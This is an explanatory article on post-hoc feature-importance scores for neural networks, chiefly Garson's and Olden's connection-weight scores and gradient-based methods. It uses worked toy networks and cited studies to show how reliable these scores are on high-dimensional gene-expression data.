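# Post-hoc feature-importance scores for neural networks and their reliability in high-dimensional data

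## What a feature-importance score measures

A feature-importance score is a number that measures how much one input variable, or feature, matters to a predictive model. Sorting the features by score gives a ranking. In a linear model, each feature has a single coefficient, which an analyst can use as a rough score. A neural network has no such number for each feature, because every input passes through many of the thousands or millions of weights that together produce the output. Post-hoc scores are an attempt to supply one. The analyst trains the network as usual, then computes a score for each feature without changing the network. Biologists use these rankings because they often measure thousands of features on a few dozen patients and want to know which ones to study next.

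### Networks, training and three families of score

A feed-forward neural network turns a list of input numbers, x1 to xp, into an output. The inputs feed a layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a connection weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called its bias, and passes the total through an activation function. A common choice is relu (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: relu(z) = max(0, z). The output unit then computes a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. Larger networks stack several hidden layers.

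With two inputs and two hidden units the whole calculation fits on one line:

f = relu(3·x1 + x2) − relu(3·x1 − x2)

The example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden relu units. The first hidden unit has weights 3 and 1, and the second has weights 3 and −1. The output is the first unit's value minus the second's, and every bias is zero. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the hidden units have values 4 and 2, so the output is 2. At x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, the weighted sums are −2 and −4, relu sets both to zero, and the output is 0.

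A real network gets its weights through training. The training program starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with the known outcomes for a set of samples, and combines the errors into one number, the loss (the average squared error, for instance). It then calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Together, these slopes form the gradient. In gradient descent, the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Because the starting weights are random, training on the same data with another random seed will usually produce a somewhat different network. A network with a low loss on the training samples may still predict new ones poorly because it can overfit, meaning that its weights have come to match chance patterns in those samples.

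Post-hoc scores fall into three families. Connection-weight scores, such as those of Garson and Olden, combine the trained weights along the paths from an input to the output. Gradient scores, such as saliency maps and integrated gradients, use the slope of the output with respect to each input. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, point out that training uses the same kind of calculation, but takes the slope of the loss with respect to the weights. Scores based on altered inputs, such as permutation importance and Shapley values, remove or shuffle a feature's values and measure how much the output or its accuracy changes.

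### Fifty patients and twenty thousand genes

Human cells carry roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes and copy the active ones into RNA. Sequencing machines count the copies, and the count for a gene is its expression level. Suppose a hospital measures the expression of every gene in tumour samples from 50 patients and records how fast each tumour grows. The expression data form a table with 50 rows and 20,000 columns. Data are high-dimensional when the number of features, p, is close to the number of samples, n, or far above it. Here p = 20,000 and n = 50, so p is 400 times n. A network with a single hidden layer of 100 units would need two million weights between its inputs and that layer, and training would have to fit all of them using 50 growth rates.

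Many different settings of the weights will fit 50 numbers. Similarly, many different lists of genes can fit the same patient data. A biomarker is a measurement doctors use as a sign of disease, and a signature is a set of biomarkers they read together. *From hype to reality*, an article on data science in personalised medicine, notes that researchers can construct many signatures that separate the same patient groups about equally well.

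Researchers rank genes mostly because careful experiments are slow. To learn what a gene does, a laboratory silences it in living cells and watches what happens, so it wants a shortlist of genes to test. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) describes using an importance analysis to flag molecular features for researchers to perturb in a follow-up experiment. In a clinical example from *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024), a doctor with a good predictive model instead wants to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease, whether a given one is strictly necessary for the best prediction, and whether some set of others could replace it.

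### From one patient to a ranking

A local score concerns one prediction, and a global score concerns a whole dataset. For a linear model, which predicts β0 + β1·x1 + … + βp·xp, Koenen and Wright treat the coefficient βj as the global effect of feature j and the product βj·xj as its local contribution. A gene with coefficient 0.5 adds 2 to the prediction for a patient whose expression level is 4, and nothing for a patient whose level is 0.

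In a network even the effect of a fixed change varies from patient to patient. Take as a simple local score the change in the example network's output when one feature rises by 1 and the other stays put, and apply it to three patients:

| Patient | x1 | x2 | Output | Change when x1 rises by 1 | Change when x2 rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
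| C | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The scores in the x1 column average to zero because the effects in patients B and C cancel, even though the network uses x1. The usual remedy is to average the absolute values instead, which gives 0.67 for x1 and 1.33 for x2, so x2 ranks first. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the mean absolute Shapley-based score as a typical global measure.

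A mean absolute score does not show the direction of an effect, and it can rank features that matter a little in every patient above features that matter a lot in a few. If a gene has a local score of 10 in one patient out of 50 and zero in the rest, its global score is 0.2, which puts it below a gene with a score of 0.3 in every patient. A researcher looking for a rare tumour subtype would need the first gene to rank higher.

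### Three meanings of "important"

A gene's high importance score may mean that the network's output depends on the gene, that the gene helps to predict tumour growth in patients generally, or that changing the gene would change tumour growth. People easily mistake one of these claims for another.

Model dependence is a property of the trained function alone. Raskutti and colleagues count a feature as irrelevant in this sense if changing it never changes the output, whatever the values of the other features. Model dependence matters to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know which features affected the output of the bank's model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use this example in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* to illustrate explanations that are "true to the model".

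Predictive value concerns the population from which the patients come. Raskutti and colleagues define it as the lowest expected error that a chosen class of models can reach without the feature, minus the lowest it can reach with all features. An informative gene can have almost no predictive value by this definition if another gene is a near copy of it, because either one alone predicts well and removing one barely increases the error. Ewald and colleagues therefore separate a feature's association with the outcome on its own from its association given all the other features, and they stress that no single score can show both.

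A feature has a causal effect if intervening to change it would change the outcome, as when a drug silences a gene. Training on observed patients does not by itself reveal such effects. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, most local scoring methods, including all the gradient-based ones, compute associations, which are causal only under assumptions about how the data were generated that authors rarely state.

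Four genes in the hospital's study are enough to pull the three meanings apart. A driver gene makes tumours grow. An upstream gene affects growth only by switching the driver on. A growing tumour in turn switches on a response gene. And a noise gene has nothing to do with tumours but happens to track growth in these 50 patients. A trained network could easily use the driver, the response gene and the noise gene and make no use of the upstream one:

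| Gene | Does the network's output depend on it? | Does it help to predict growth in new patients? | Would changing it change growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | yes | yes | yes |
| Upstream | no | not once the driver is known | yes |
| Response | yes | yes | no |
| Noise | yes | no | no |

A laboratory that followed a perfectly accurate account of this network would investigate the response gene and the noise gene but leave out the upstream gene, which might be a good drug target.

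These patterns are realistic. The upstream gene follows a standard causal chain that Raskutti and colleagues use to separate causation from prediction. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) produced the equivalent of noise genes by fitting a model to 20 features of pure noise, several of which the model used. They also built a linear model that gave nearly equal weight to five features, three of which did not cause the outcome. In medicine, doctors use prognostic signatures to predict the course of breast cancer, and many researchers thought the genes in these signatures were clues to the disease's mechanism. *Grand Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Molecular Medicine* cites work showing that the signatures predict outcomes sensibly but have no value for revealing causes.

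### Faithfulness, stability and recovery

Three standards for judging a score correspond only partly to these meanings.

Faithfulness is how well a score reflects what the trained model's output depends on. It is the standard for claims about model dependence, but it is hard to test because the correct contributions are unknown. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

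Stability is how little a ranking changes when the analyst retrains the network with another random seed or on slightly different data. The analyst can easily measure it by training the network twice, computing the scores each time, and comparing the two rankings, for example by counting the genes that appear in the top 100 of both. This requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings or the biology.

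Recovery is how many of the features known to determine the outcome appear at the top of the ranking. Researchers who need a ranking don't already know the right features, so they usually measure recovery on an artificial outcome calculated from features they chose. Chen and colleagues took real expression data for 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and picked 40 of the genes at random. They simulated a drug response equal to the sum of those 40 expression levels plus random noise. They then trained a model on this response, ranked the genes by their average absolute local score, and counted the chosen genes from the top down. A random ordering would put 1.6 of the 40 in the top 40 on average, so a count well above that is evidence of real recovery. The simulated response is simpler than real biology, so good recovery on it does not guarantee good recovery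 for a real drug.

A score can meet any one of these standards and fail the other two. For example, if a badly overfitted network's output depends mostly on noise genes, a faithful score correctly ranks those genes highest. But after retraining, a different set of noise genes ranks highest, and none of them is related to the disease.

Stability is the easiest of the three to obtain. An analyst could rank the genes by average expression level without looking at the network, and the list would be identical after every retraining with a new seed. Raskutti and colleagues note more generally that a conclusion about importance can be stable but consistently target the wrong notion of relevance, or target the right notion but be unstable in small samples. A published ranking that reappears on retraining has therefore passed a necessary but fairly weak check.

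A score can achieve recovery without faithfulness when genes are correlated. Suppose two genes rise and fall together, only one affects the outcome, and the network uses the other. A score that shares credit between correlated features will rank the true gene higher even though the network doesn't use it. This misdescribes the network but helps the biologist. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of credit-sharing recovered more of their planted genes from a sparse linear model. Recovery doesn't require stability either. With 40 planted genes, two trainings could each place 20 of them in the top 40, far better than chance, and the two lists might still have no genes in common.

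## Scores computed from connection weights

Connection-weight scores are the simplest of the three families. They require only the trained weights and take moments to compute, even with thousands of genes. Garson published the first widely used score in *AI Expert* in 1991, and Olden and Jackson proposed its main alternative in *Ecological Modelling* in 2002. Both assume that an input with large weights along its paths to the output should have a large effect.

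In a network with one hidden layer, let w_ik be the weight from input i to hidden unit k, and v_k the weight from hidden unit k to the output. The path from input i through unit k then has the product w_ik · v_k. The example network, f = relu(3·x1 + x2) − relu(3·x1 − x2), has four paths:

| Path | Input weight | Output weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 through unit 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| x1 through unit 2 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
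| x2 through unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 through unit 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

### Garson's algorithm

Garson's algorithm turns the products into percentages. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, set out the steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every path product.
2. Within each hidden unit, divide each input's value by the total for that unit. This gives the input's share of the unit.
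3. Add up each input's shares over all hidden units.
4. Divide by the grand total, so that the scores sum to 100%.

As formulas, with r_ik for the share of input i in hidden unit k and G_i for the final score:

r_ik = |w_ik · v_k| / Σ_m |w_mk · v_k|

G_i = Σ_k r_ik / Σ_m Σ_k r_mk

In the example network, through each hidden unit, the path from x1 has size 3 and the path from x2 has size 1. The share of x1 is therefore 3/4 in each unit, so Garson's algorithm gives x1 75% and x2 25%.

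In the first formula, the output weight v_k appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, leaving r_ik = |w_ik| / Σ_m |w_mk|. As a result, a hidden unit that barely affects the output counts as much as the unit that dominates it. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, an enzyme study, prints the formula with the output weights and then simplified without them. The source code of the R package NeuralNetTools performs the same calculation.

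Other authors use a version in which the output weight survives. Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, give Garson's formula with each share multiplied by |v_k| before the shares are summed, and *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* follows the same form:

G_i = Σ_k |v_k| · r_ik / Σ_k |v_k|

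The two versions agree on the example network because both of its output weights have size 1. They differ on a network with three inputs and four hidden units, which the blogger csiu (2017) worked through in *Day32* using weights published by Ibrahim in 2013. All twelve path products in that network are positive. The products through the first hidden unit add up to 48, and those through the fourth add up to 5.

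| Score, as a percentage of the total | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garson, output weights cancelled | 18 | 57 | 25 |
| Garson, output weights kept | 12 | 65 | 23 |
| Sum of path products | 10 | 69 | 21 |

The ranking is the same in every row, but x1's share is almost twice as large in the first row as in the last. This is because x1 has its largest share in the weak fourth unit, which the cancelled version counts as much as the other units. A researcher who reads a percentage "by Garson's algorithm" needs to check which formula produced it. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* uses Garson's name for an expression built from squared and absolute weights that matches neither version.

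Because of the absolute values, no version shows whether a feature raises or lowers the output. The algorithm also assumes a single hidden layer, and the function in NeuralNetTools stops with an error if the network has more. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* describes an extension to two hidden layers.

### Olden's connection-weight score

Olden and Jackson kept the signs and dropped the shares. Their score for input i is the plain sum of its path products:

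R_i = Σ_k w_ik · v_k

For the example network, Olden's score is 3 − 3 = 0 for x1 and 1 + 1 = 2 for x2, whereas Garson's algorithm ranks x1 first by a wide margin.

Before Olden and Jackson used this sum of products in 2002, Mak and Blanning had described a measure by Yoon and colleagues that divides the same sum by a total over all inputs. Olden and Jackson added a way to test the sums for significance by retraining the network on shuffled outcomes.

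Supporters of the score see the cancellation as its main advantage. Kingston and colleagues argue that if an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, the opposing effects should reduce the input's importance, whereas Garson's algorithm adds their sizes together and increases it. The help page for the R function, NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights*, makes the same argument.

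Olden's score also extends easily to deeper networks. Write the weights between each pair of layers as a matrix, with one row for each sending unit and one column for each receiving unit. The scores for all the inputs are then the product of these matrices:

R = W1 · W2 · … · WL · v

Here W1 holds the weights from the inputs to the first hidden layer, WL those into the last hidden layer, and v those from the last hidden layer to the output. With 1,000 genes, a first hidden layer of 50 units and a second of 10, W1 is a 1,000 × 50 matrix, W2 is 50 × 10, and v is a column of 10 numbers. Their product is a column of 1,000 scores, each of which sums the products of the weights along 500 paths. NeuralNetTools computes the scores by multiplying backwards from the output, one layer at a time.

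Lee, Azarian and Pecht (2020), in *An Explainable Deep Learning-based Prognostic Model for Rotating Machinery*, give the same layer-by-layer rule but advise using it only for networks with few layers, because it leaves out the activation functions. Depth makes this worse because the matrix product includes every path through the network, even those that carry no signal for a given patient. If half the ReLU units in each layer output zero for that patient, only a quarter of the paths through two hidden layers carry any signal, and only one in sixteen through four.

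### Why x1 scores zero

With x2 = 1, moving x1 from −1 to 1 raises the network's output from 0 to 2. The output therefore depends on x1, so a score of 0 for x1 is incorrect.

In this network, x1 works as a switch for x2. When 3·x1 is greater than |x2|, both hidden units are on and the output is (3·x1 + x2) − (3·x1 − x2) = 2·x2. When 3·x1 is less than −|x2|, both units are off and the output is 0. A receptor gene could act as this kind of switch if a hormone speeds up growth only in tumours that carry the receptor. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Turning on the switch raises the output by 2 when x2 = 1 and lowers it by 2 when x2 = −1.

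Olden's score misses the switch because it treats both hidden units as permanently on. Deleting relu from the example network leaves

(3·x1 + x2) − (3·x1 − x2) = 2·x2

which really does have a coefficient of 0 for x1 and 2 for x2. The same holds for any network with one hidden layer. Let z_k be the weighted sum entering hidden unit k, bias included, and let φ′(z_k) be the slope of the activation function at that point. By the chain rule, the slope of the network's output with respect to input i is

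∂f/∂x_i = Σ_k w_ik · φ′(z_k) · v_k

Olden's score is this expression with every φ′(z_k) replaced by 1, which makes it the gradient of the network without its activation functions and biases. If the network has no activation functions to begin with, the score equals the true gradient. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, a guide for metabolomics researchers, notes that with linear activations an analyst can read feature contributions directly from the model's linear coefficients. For a relu network, φ′ is 1 when a unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the score equals the true gradient wherever all the units are on, and usually nowhere else.

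The biases matter because they help to decide which units are on. Consider a second network with the same weights as the example network and a bias of 100 in each hidden unit:

g = relu(3·x1 + x2 + 100) − relu(3·x1 − x2 + 100)

For inputs of ordinary size, both units are always on and g is exactly 2·x2. Here x1 has no effect, so Olden's 0 is right and Garson's 75% is badly wrong. In the original network x1 does have an effect, so Olden's 0 is wrong. The two networks differ only in their biases, which neither formula includes, so each method gives the same scores for both. No score computed from the connection weights alone could distinguish the two networks.

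In 1998, Mak and Blanning pointed out that both Garson's measure and Yoon's omit the slope of the hidden units' activation function. Their networks used a logistic activation, an S-shaped curve whose slope is h·(1 − h) when the unit's output is h. The slope is 0.25 in the middle of the curve but only about 0.01 when h = 0.99, so a weight into a nearly saturated unit has about a twenty-fifth of the effect it would have in the middle of the curve. They proposed averaging each hidden unit's slope over the training samples and multiplying each path product through that unit by the average before summing.

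The correction helps with saturated units, but it can still give x1 a score of 0. For relu, a unit's average slope is the fraction of samples in which it is on. In the earlier table, the three patients have (x1, x2) equal to (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each hidden unit is on for two of the three, so both average slopes are 2/3, and the corrected score for x1 is 2/3 · 3 − 2/3 · 3 = 0. If the data contained only the first two patients, unit 1 would always be on and unit 2 would be on half the time, so x1 would score 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Averaging before taking absolute values lets x1's positive effects in some patients cancel its negative effects in others.

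Mak and Blanning tried their measure on a network that predicted whether a firm should launch a new product, using judgments from 36 business students on seven yes-or-no factors. Their measure and those of Yoon and Garson all ranked the firm's position in its industry first, while logit regression, discriminant analysis and a decision-tree method all ranked expected growth in demand first. Mak and Blanning could not say with confidence why the two groups of methods differed, and the comparison cannot show which group was better because the correct ranking is unknown.

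### One function, many sets of weights

Different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function, and so make the same predictions, but give different connection-weight scores.

The version of Garson's algorithm that keeps the output weights can give different scores to two networks that make the same predictions. In a network with two hidden relu units that have input weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) and output weights of 1, the two inputs score 50% each by symmetry. Multiplying the first unit's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 changes no prediction, because relu(10·z) = 10·relu(z). But the first unit's shares are now weighted by 0.1 and the second unit's by 1, so the score for x1 becomes (0.1 · 0.75 + 1 · 0.25) / 1.1, or about 30%, and x2 gets about 70%.

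This rescaling does not affect the version in which output weights cancel, but duplicating a unit does. Replacing the first unit with two identical copies, each with half the output weight, leaves every prediction unchanged, but the score then counts that unit's heavier weighting of x1 twice.

| Network (all three compute the same function) | Garson, weights kept | Garson, weights cancelled | Olden |
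|---|---|---|---|
| relu(3·x1 + x2) + relu(x1 + 3·x2) | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 4 / 4 |
| 0.1·relu(30·x1 + 10·x2) + relu(x1 + 3·x2) | 30 / 70 | 50 / 50 | 4 / 4 |
| 0.5·relu(3·x1 + x2) + 0.5·relu(3·x1 + x2) + relu(x1 + 3·x2) | 50 / 50 | 58 / 42 | 4 / 4 |

Olden's score passes both of these tests, since a sum of products doesn't change when a factor moves from one weight to another or when a unit splits in two. It fails a third. The function x1 + x2 gives its inputs equal roles, and a relu network can build each term in two ways. One is a pair of units, relu(x1) − relu(−x1), which equals x1 everywhere. The other is a single shifted unit, relu(x2 + 5) − 5, which equals x2 whenever x2 is above −5. The network

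relu(x1) − relu(−x1) + relu(x2 + 5) − 5

therefore computes x1 + x2 for every x2 above −5. But Olden's score gives x1 a 2, because it counts both units in the pair as on at once, and gives x2 a 1. Swapping the two constructions reverses the ranking.

Extra hidden units can raise Olden's score by any amount without changing a network's predictions over a given range. For x2 above −5, the expression relu(x2) − relu(−x2) − relu(x2 + 5) + 5 is zero. Adding 1,000 times this expression to a network takes three extra hidden units and changes none of its predictions in that range, but it raises Olden's score for x2 by 1,000. Gradient descent is unlikely to produce anything so contrived, but the loss measures only how accurate the predictions are, so it doesn't favour weights whose path products are meaningful.

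On the user forum of the software company SAS, employee Wendy Czika also advised against calculating importance from weights because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model. Her colleague Brett Wujek suggested training a decision tree to imitate the network's outputs and using the tree to judge importance instead.

Kingston and colleagues provide an example from actual training. They generated a time series in which each value depended on three earlier ones, with coefficients of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5 for the values one, four and nine steps back, plus random noise. A network given only those three inputs, with no hidden units, had connection-weight sums of 0.315, −0.680 and −0.555, which are close to the truth. They also trained a network with two hidden units on all of the previous 15 values, 12 of which were irrelevant. Its errors were practically the same (0.542 against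 0.544), and on a plot the two networks' outputs almost coincided. Its connection-weight sums looked like this:

| Input | True coefficient | 3 inputs, no hidden units | 15 inputs, 2 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step back | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| 4 steps back | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| 9 steps back | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| 12 steps back | 0 | not included | 3.498 |
| 13 steps back | 0 | not included | 3.530 |

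The two highest scores belong to inputs that have no effect in the true process. A likely reason is that the weights led into a hidden unit on a flat part of its activation curve, where even large weights barely change the output, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this. Kingston and colleagues reported this network as an intermediate stage, and only the three correct inputs remained after repeated rounds of a version of Olden and Jackson's shuffling test. However, their example had 12 irrelevant inputs, and a gene-expression study may have thousands.

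### Units of measurement

The weights also depend on each feature's units. If a new instrument reports x1 in a smaller unit, so that every value is ten times larger, the example network needs weights of 0.3 on x1 instead of 3 to compute the same function. Garson's share for x1 then drops from 75% to 0.3/1.3, or 23%, which reverses the ranking.

Olden's score also ignores how much each input varies. If a linear network predicts 0.002·a + 0.5·b, b scores far higher than a. But if a is a raw count that typically varies by 1,000 from patient to patient and b typically varies by 1, then a changes the prediction by about 2 and b by 0.5.

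The usual remedy is to rescale the features before training, but the choice of scale also affects the ranking. Features can be stretched to run from 0 to 1, or divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically vary. For example, a gene that is on (1) in one patient out of 50 and off (0) in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.14, while a gene that is on in 25 of the 50 has a standard deviation of 0.5. Both have a range of 1. If the network's output rises by the same amount when either gene switches on, scaling by range gives them equal scores, but scaling by standard deviation gives the common gene about three and a half times the score of the rare one. Both scores are valid, but the range-based score reflects how much a gene matters when it is on, and the other reflects how much it contributes to differences between patients.

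Rescaling the inputs does not make scores from separate networks comparable. The NeuralNetTools help page advises users to interpret only the relative size and sign of Olden's scores within one model.

### The 2003 and 2004 comparisons

Ecologists were early users of these scores, and the best-known evidence for them comes from an exchange in *Ecological Modelling*. In 2003, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, compared seven methods on a network that predicted the density of brown trout nests from features of the habitat. The methods were:

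- partial derivatives, which use the slope of the output with respect to each input
- a connection-weight method (Garson's)
- perturbation, which adds noise to one input at a time
- profiles, which vary one input while holding the others fixed
- three stepwise methods, which add, remove or fix inputs and record the change in error

Gevrey and colleagues judged partial derivatives the most useful method because they gave the most complete results. They thought the weights method classified the inputs well but was unstable, and they ranked the classical stepwise method last.

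Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, objected that the earlier comparison on trout habitat data could not show which method was accurate, because nobody knows which habitat features truly matter to trout. They repeated the comparison on simulated data with relationships they had defined themselves, and added Olden's connection-weight score. For each method, they measured the similarity between the true and estimated rankings of the predictors. The similarity averaged 0.92 for Olden's score and ranged from 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm, the one ecologists used most, did worst. Only Olden's score consistently ranked all the predictors correctly. The other methods identified either the first few or none.

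This is a good reason to prefer Olden's score to Garson's on data like the paper's. The abstract also states that the results can be generalised to other data, but it doesn't mention interactions between features or datasets with more features than samples, the two conditions under which the score is most likely to mislead. An interaction can produce cancellation like that in the example network, however well the score does on average in a simulation. When features outnumber samples, many different settings of the weights fit the data, and each has its own path products.

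Simulations by Kingston and colleagues, with a three-input network, and in *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013), a post on the blog R is my friend, also favour signed weight scores, but both used linear outcomes. The blog post modified Garson's algorithm to keep the sign of each effect, then tested it on 10,000 samples with eight correlated inputs and an outcome that was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The scores closely followed the true coefficients, and the post suggested trying interactions and squared terms next. With a linear outcome and 1,250 samples per input, an ordinary regression would also have recovered those coefficients, so the test shows that the score works where a neural network is unnecessary.

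### Retraining and averaging

Later studies have not reached a consensus. De Oña and Garrido (2014) review several of them in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*. Palmer and Montaño argued in 2002 that earlier work had already shown weight-based methods to be ineffective. By contrast, Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, proposed randomising one input at a time and tested the method on simulated data. According to de Oña and Garrido, it and Olden's score performed equally well. Researchers still use Olden's score on molecular data. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors*, for instance, calls it reliable but acknowledges that no importance method for neural networks is a gold standard.

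De Oña and Garrido's experiment shows how much the scores can vary even in an easy setting. They used 858 survey responses in which bus passengers in Granada rated 12 aspects of the service, such as frequency, speed and cleanliness. They trained 50 networks, each with six hidden units, that differed only in their random starting weights. Under Olden's score, the relative importance of any of the 12 aspects could fall almost anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the network. Perturbation and profiles gave narrower ranges for some aspects. For example, the importance of service frequency never fell below 55% with perturbation or 70% with profiles.

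The swings must come partly from the networks having learned different functions, and not only from the arbitrariness of the weights, because partial derivatives, which take the activation functions into account, varied even more. De Oña and Garrido recommend averaging each feature's importance over all 50 networks, and found that the four methods then produced similar rankings. Averaging reduces the influence of any one set of starting weights, but it doesn't fix effects that cancel in every network, so averaging over 50 copies of the example network would still give x1 a score of 0.

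## Scores computed from gradients

Gradient scores, unlike connection-weight scores, reflect which hidden units are on for each patient. The analyst feeds one patient's data through the trained network and calculates how steeply the output rises or falls as each feature changes. This gives every feature a local score.

### The saliency score

The saliency score is the slope itself:

S_i(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x_i

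Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed gradient scores for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). The features are the image's pixels, and a saliency map highlights those where a small change would most affect the network's score for a class. Many authors use the absolute value of the gradient, which hides whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the class score.

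Calculating the gradient takes one forward pass, which computes the output, and one backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the inputs. The backward pass produces the slopes for all features at once, so 20,000 genes still need only two passes.

The example network, f = relu(3·x1 + x2) − relu(3·x1 − x2), has a different pair of slopes for each combination of active units. If x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the combinations occur this often:

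| Hidden units that are on | Share of inputs | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5/12 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 5/12 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1/12 | 3 | 1 |
| Only the second | 1/12 | −3 | 1 |

The mean absolute slope is 3 · 2/12 = 0.5 for x1 and 2 · 5/12 + 1 · 2/12 = 1 for x2. The signed mean for x1 is 0 because the slopes of 3 and −3 cancel. Gradients therefore detect x1, which Olden's score misses, but only if the analyst averages their absolute values.

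Gradients are also identical for networks that compute the same function. Splitting a hidden unit in two or rescaling its weights doesn't change them, as long as the function is preserved. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this property implementation invariance.

A feature can have a steep slope without carrying information about the outcome. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, point out that a model also needs weights to cancel disturbances in its inputs. Suppose the reading for gene A equals tumour growth plus a measurement error, and the reading for gene B is only that error. A network can recover growth by computing A − B. The slopes are 1 and −1, so the two genes get equal absolute scores, although B is unrelated to tumour growth. The scores correctly describe the network's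 sensitivity to each gene, but a biologist would be wrong to infer from them that B is a disease gene.

### Gradient times input and relevance propagation

A slope describes the effect of a small change in a feature, not the feature's contribution to the prediction. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments that together grow to 1.05·x1 + 10·x2 in ten years, where x1 and x2 are the amounts invested. The second investment has the larger slope, so the next dollar should go there. But if someone invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final sum and the second $10,000.

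Gradient times input measures this kind of contribution:

GI_i(x) = x_i · ∂f(x)/∂x_i

Gradient × input, the product of a feature's value and the output's slope with respect to that feature, takes no more computation than the saliency score. It also does not depend on the units of measurement, since a unit ten times smaller makes the value ten times larger and the slope ten times smaller, so the product stays the same. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were set to zero.

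Zero is therefore a hidden reference point, and it isn't always a good one. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, every pixel of the ball scores 0, even when the network correctly recognises the ball. Similarly, a tumour may grow because it has lost a gene that normally restrains growth. That gene's expression level is 0, so its score is 0 too. Moving the zero point also changes the scores. With a slope of 0.5, a reading of 4 gets a score of 2, but if a new instrument adds 10 to every reading, the same patient's score becomes 7.

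Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) aims at the same kind of decomposition by another route. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it to divide a classifier's prediction among the pixels of an image. The algorithm starts with the output value, calls it relevance, and hands it back one layer at a time. Each unit k passes its relevance R_k to the units j below it in proportion to what they fed into it:

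R_j = Σ_k (a_j · w_jk / z_k) · R_k

Here a_j is the value of unit j, w_jk is the weight from j to k, and z_k is the weighted sum entering k, including its bias. In the example network at the point (1, 1), the output is 4 − 2 = 2, so the first hidden unit gets a relevance of 4 and the second gets −2. The first unit received 3 from x1 and 1 from x2, so its relevance of 4 splits into 3 and 1. The second received 3 and −1, so its relevance of −2 splits into −3 and 1. The totals are 0 for x1 and 2 for x2.

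The relevances add up to the same total, 2, in every layer, which *What is relevant in a text document?* calls layer-wise conservation. In a network with biases, part of the relevance goes to the biases instead of the inputs.

Gradient times input also gives (0, 2) at this point. Shrikumar and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues both proved that this basic form of LRP equals gradient times input in any relu network. With other activation functions, this form of LRP can fail badly. Ancona and colleagues show that it in effect replaces an activation's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For the S-shaped logistic function, the output at z = 0.01 is about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. A few features can then receive nearly all the relevance.

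### Averaging over nearby inputs

The gradient of a relu network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. In the example network, a patient at (0.30, 1) has slopes of (3, 1), and a nearly identical patient at (0.35, 1) has slopes of (0, 2). Large networks have many such jumps. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the slopes for a single pixel fluctuated strongly even though the network's classification stayed the same.

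Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the slopes over n copies of the input with random noise added:

SG_i(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k S_i(x + ε_k)

Each ε_k is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with σ at 10–20% of the range of the inputs, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, SmoothGrad takes about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient. With σ at 10% of the range, the two patients above get similar scores of about (1.7, 1.4) and (1.4, 1.5).

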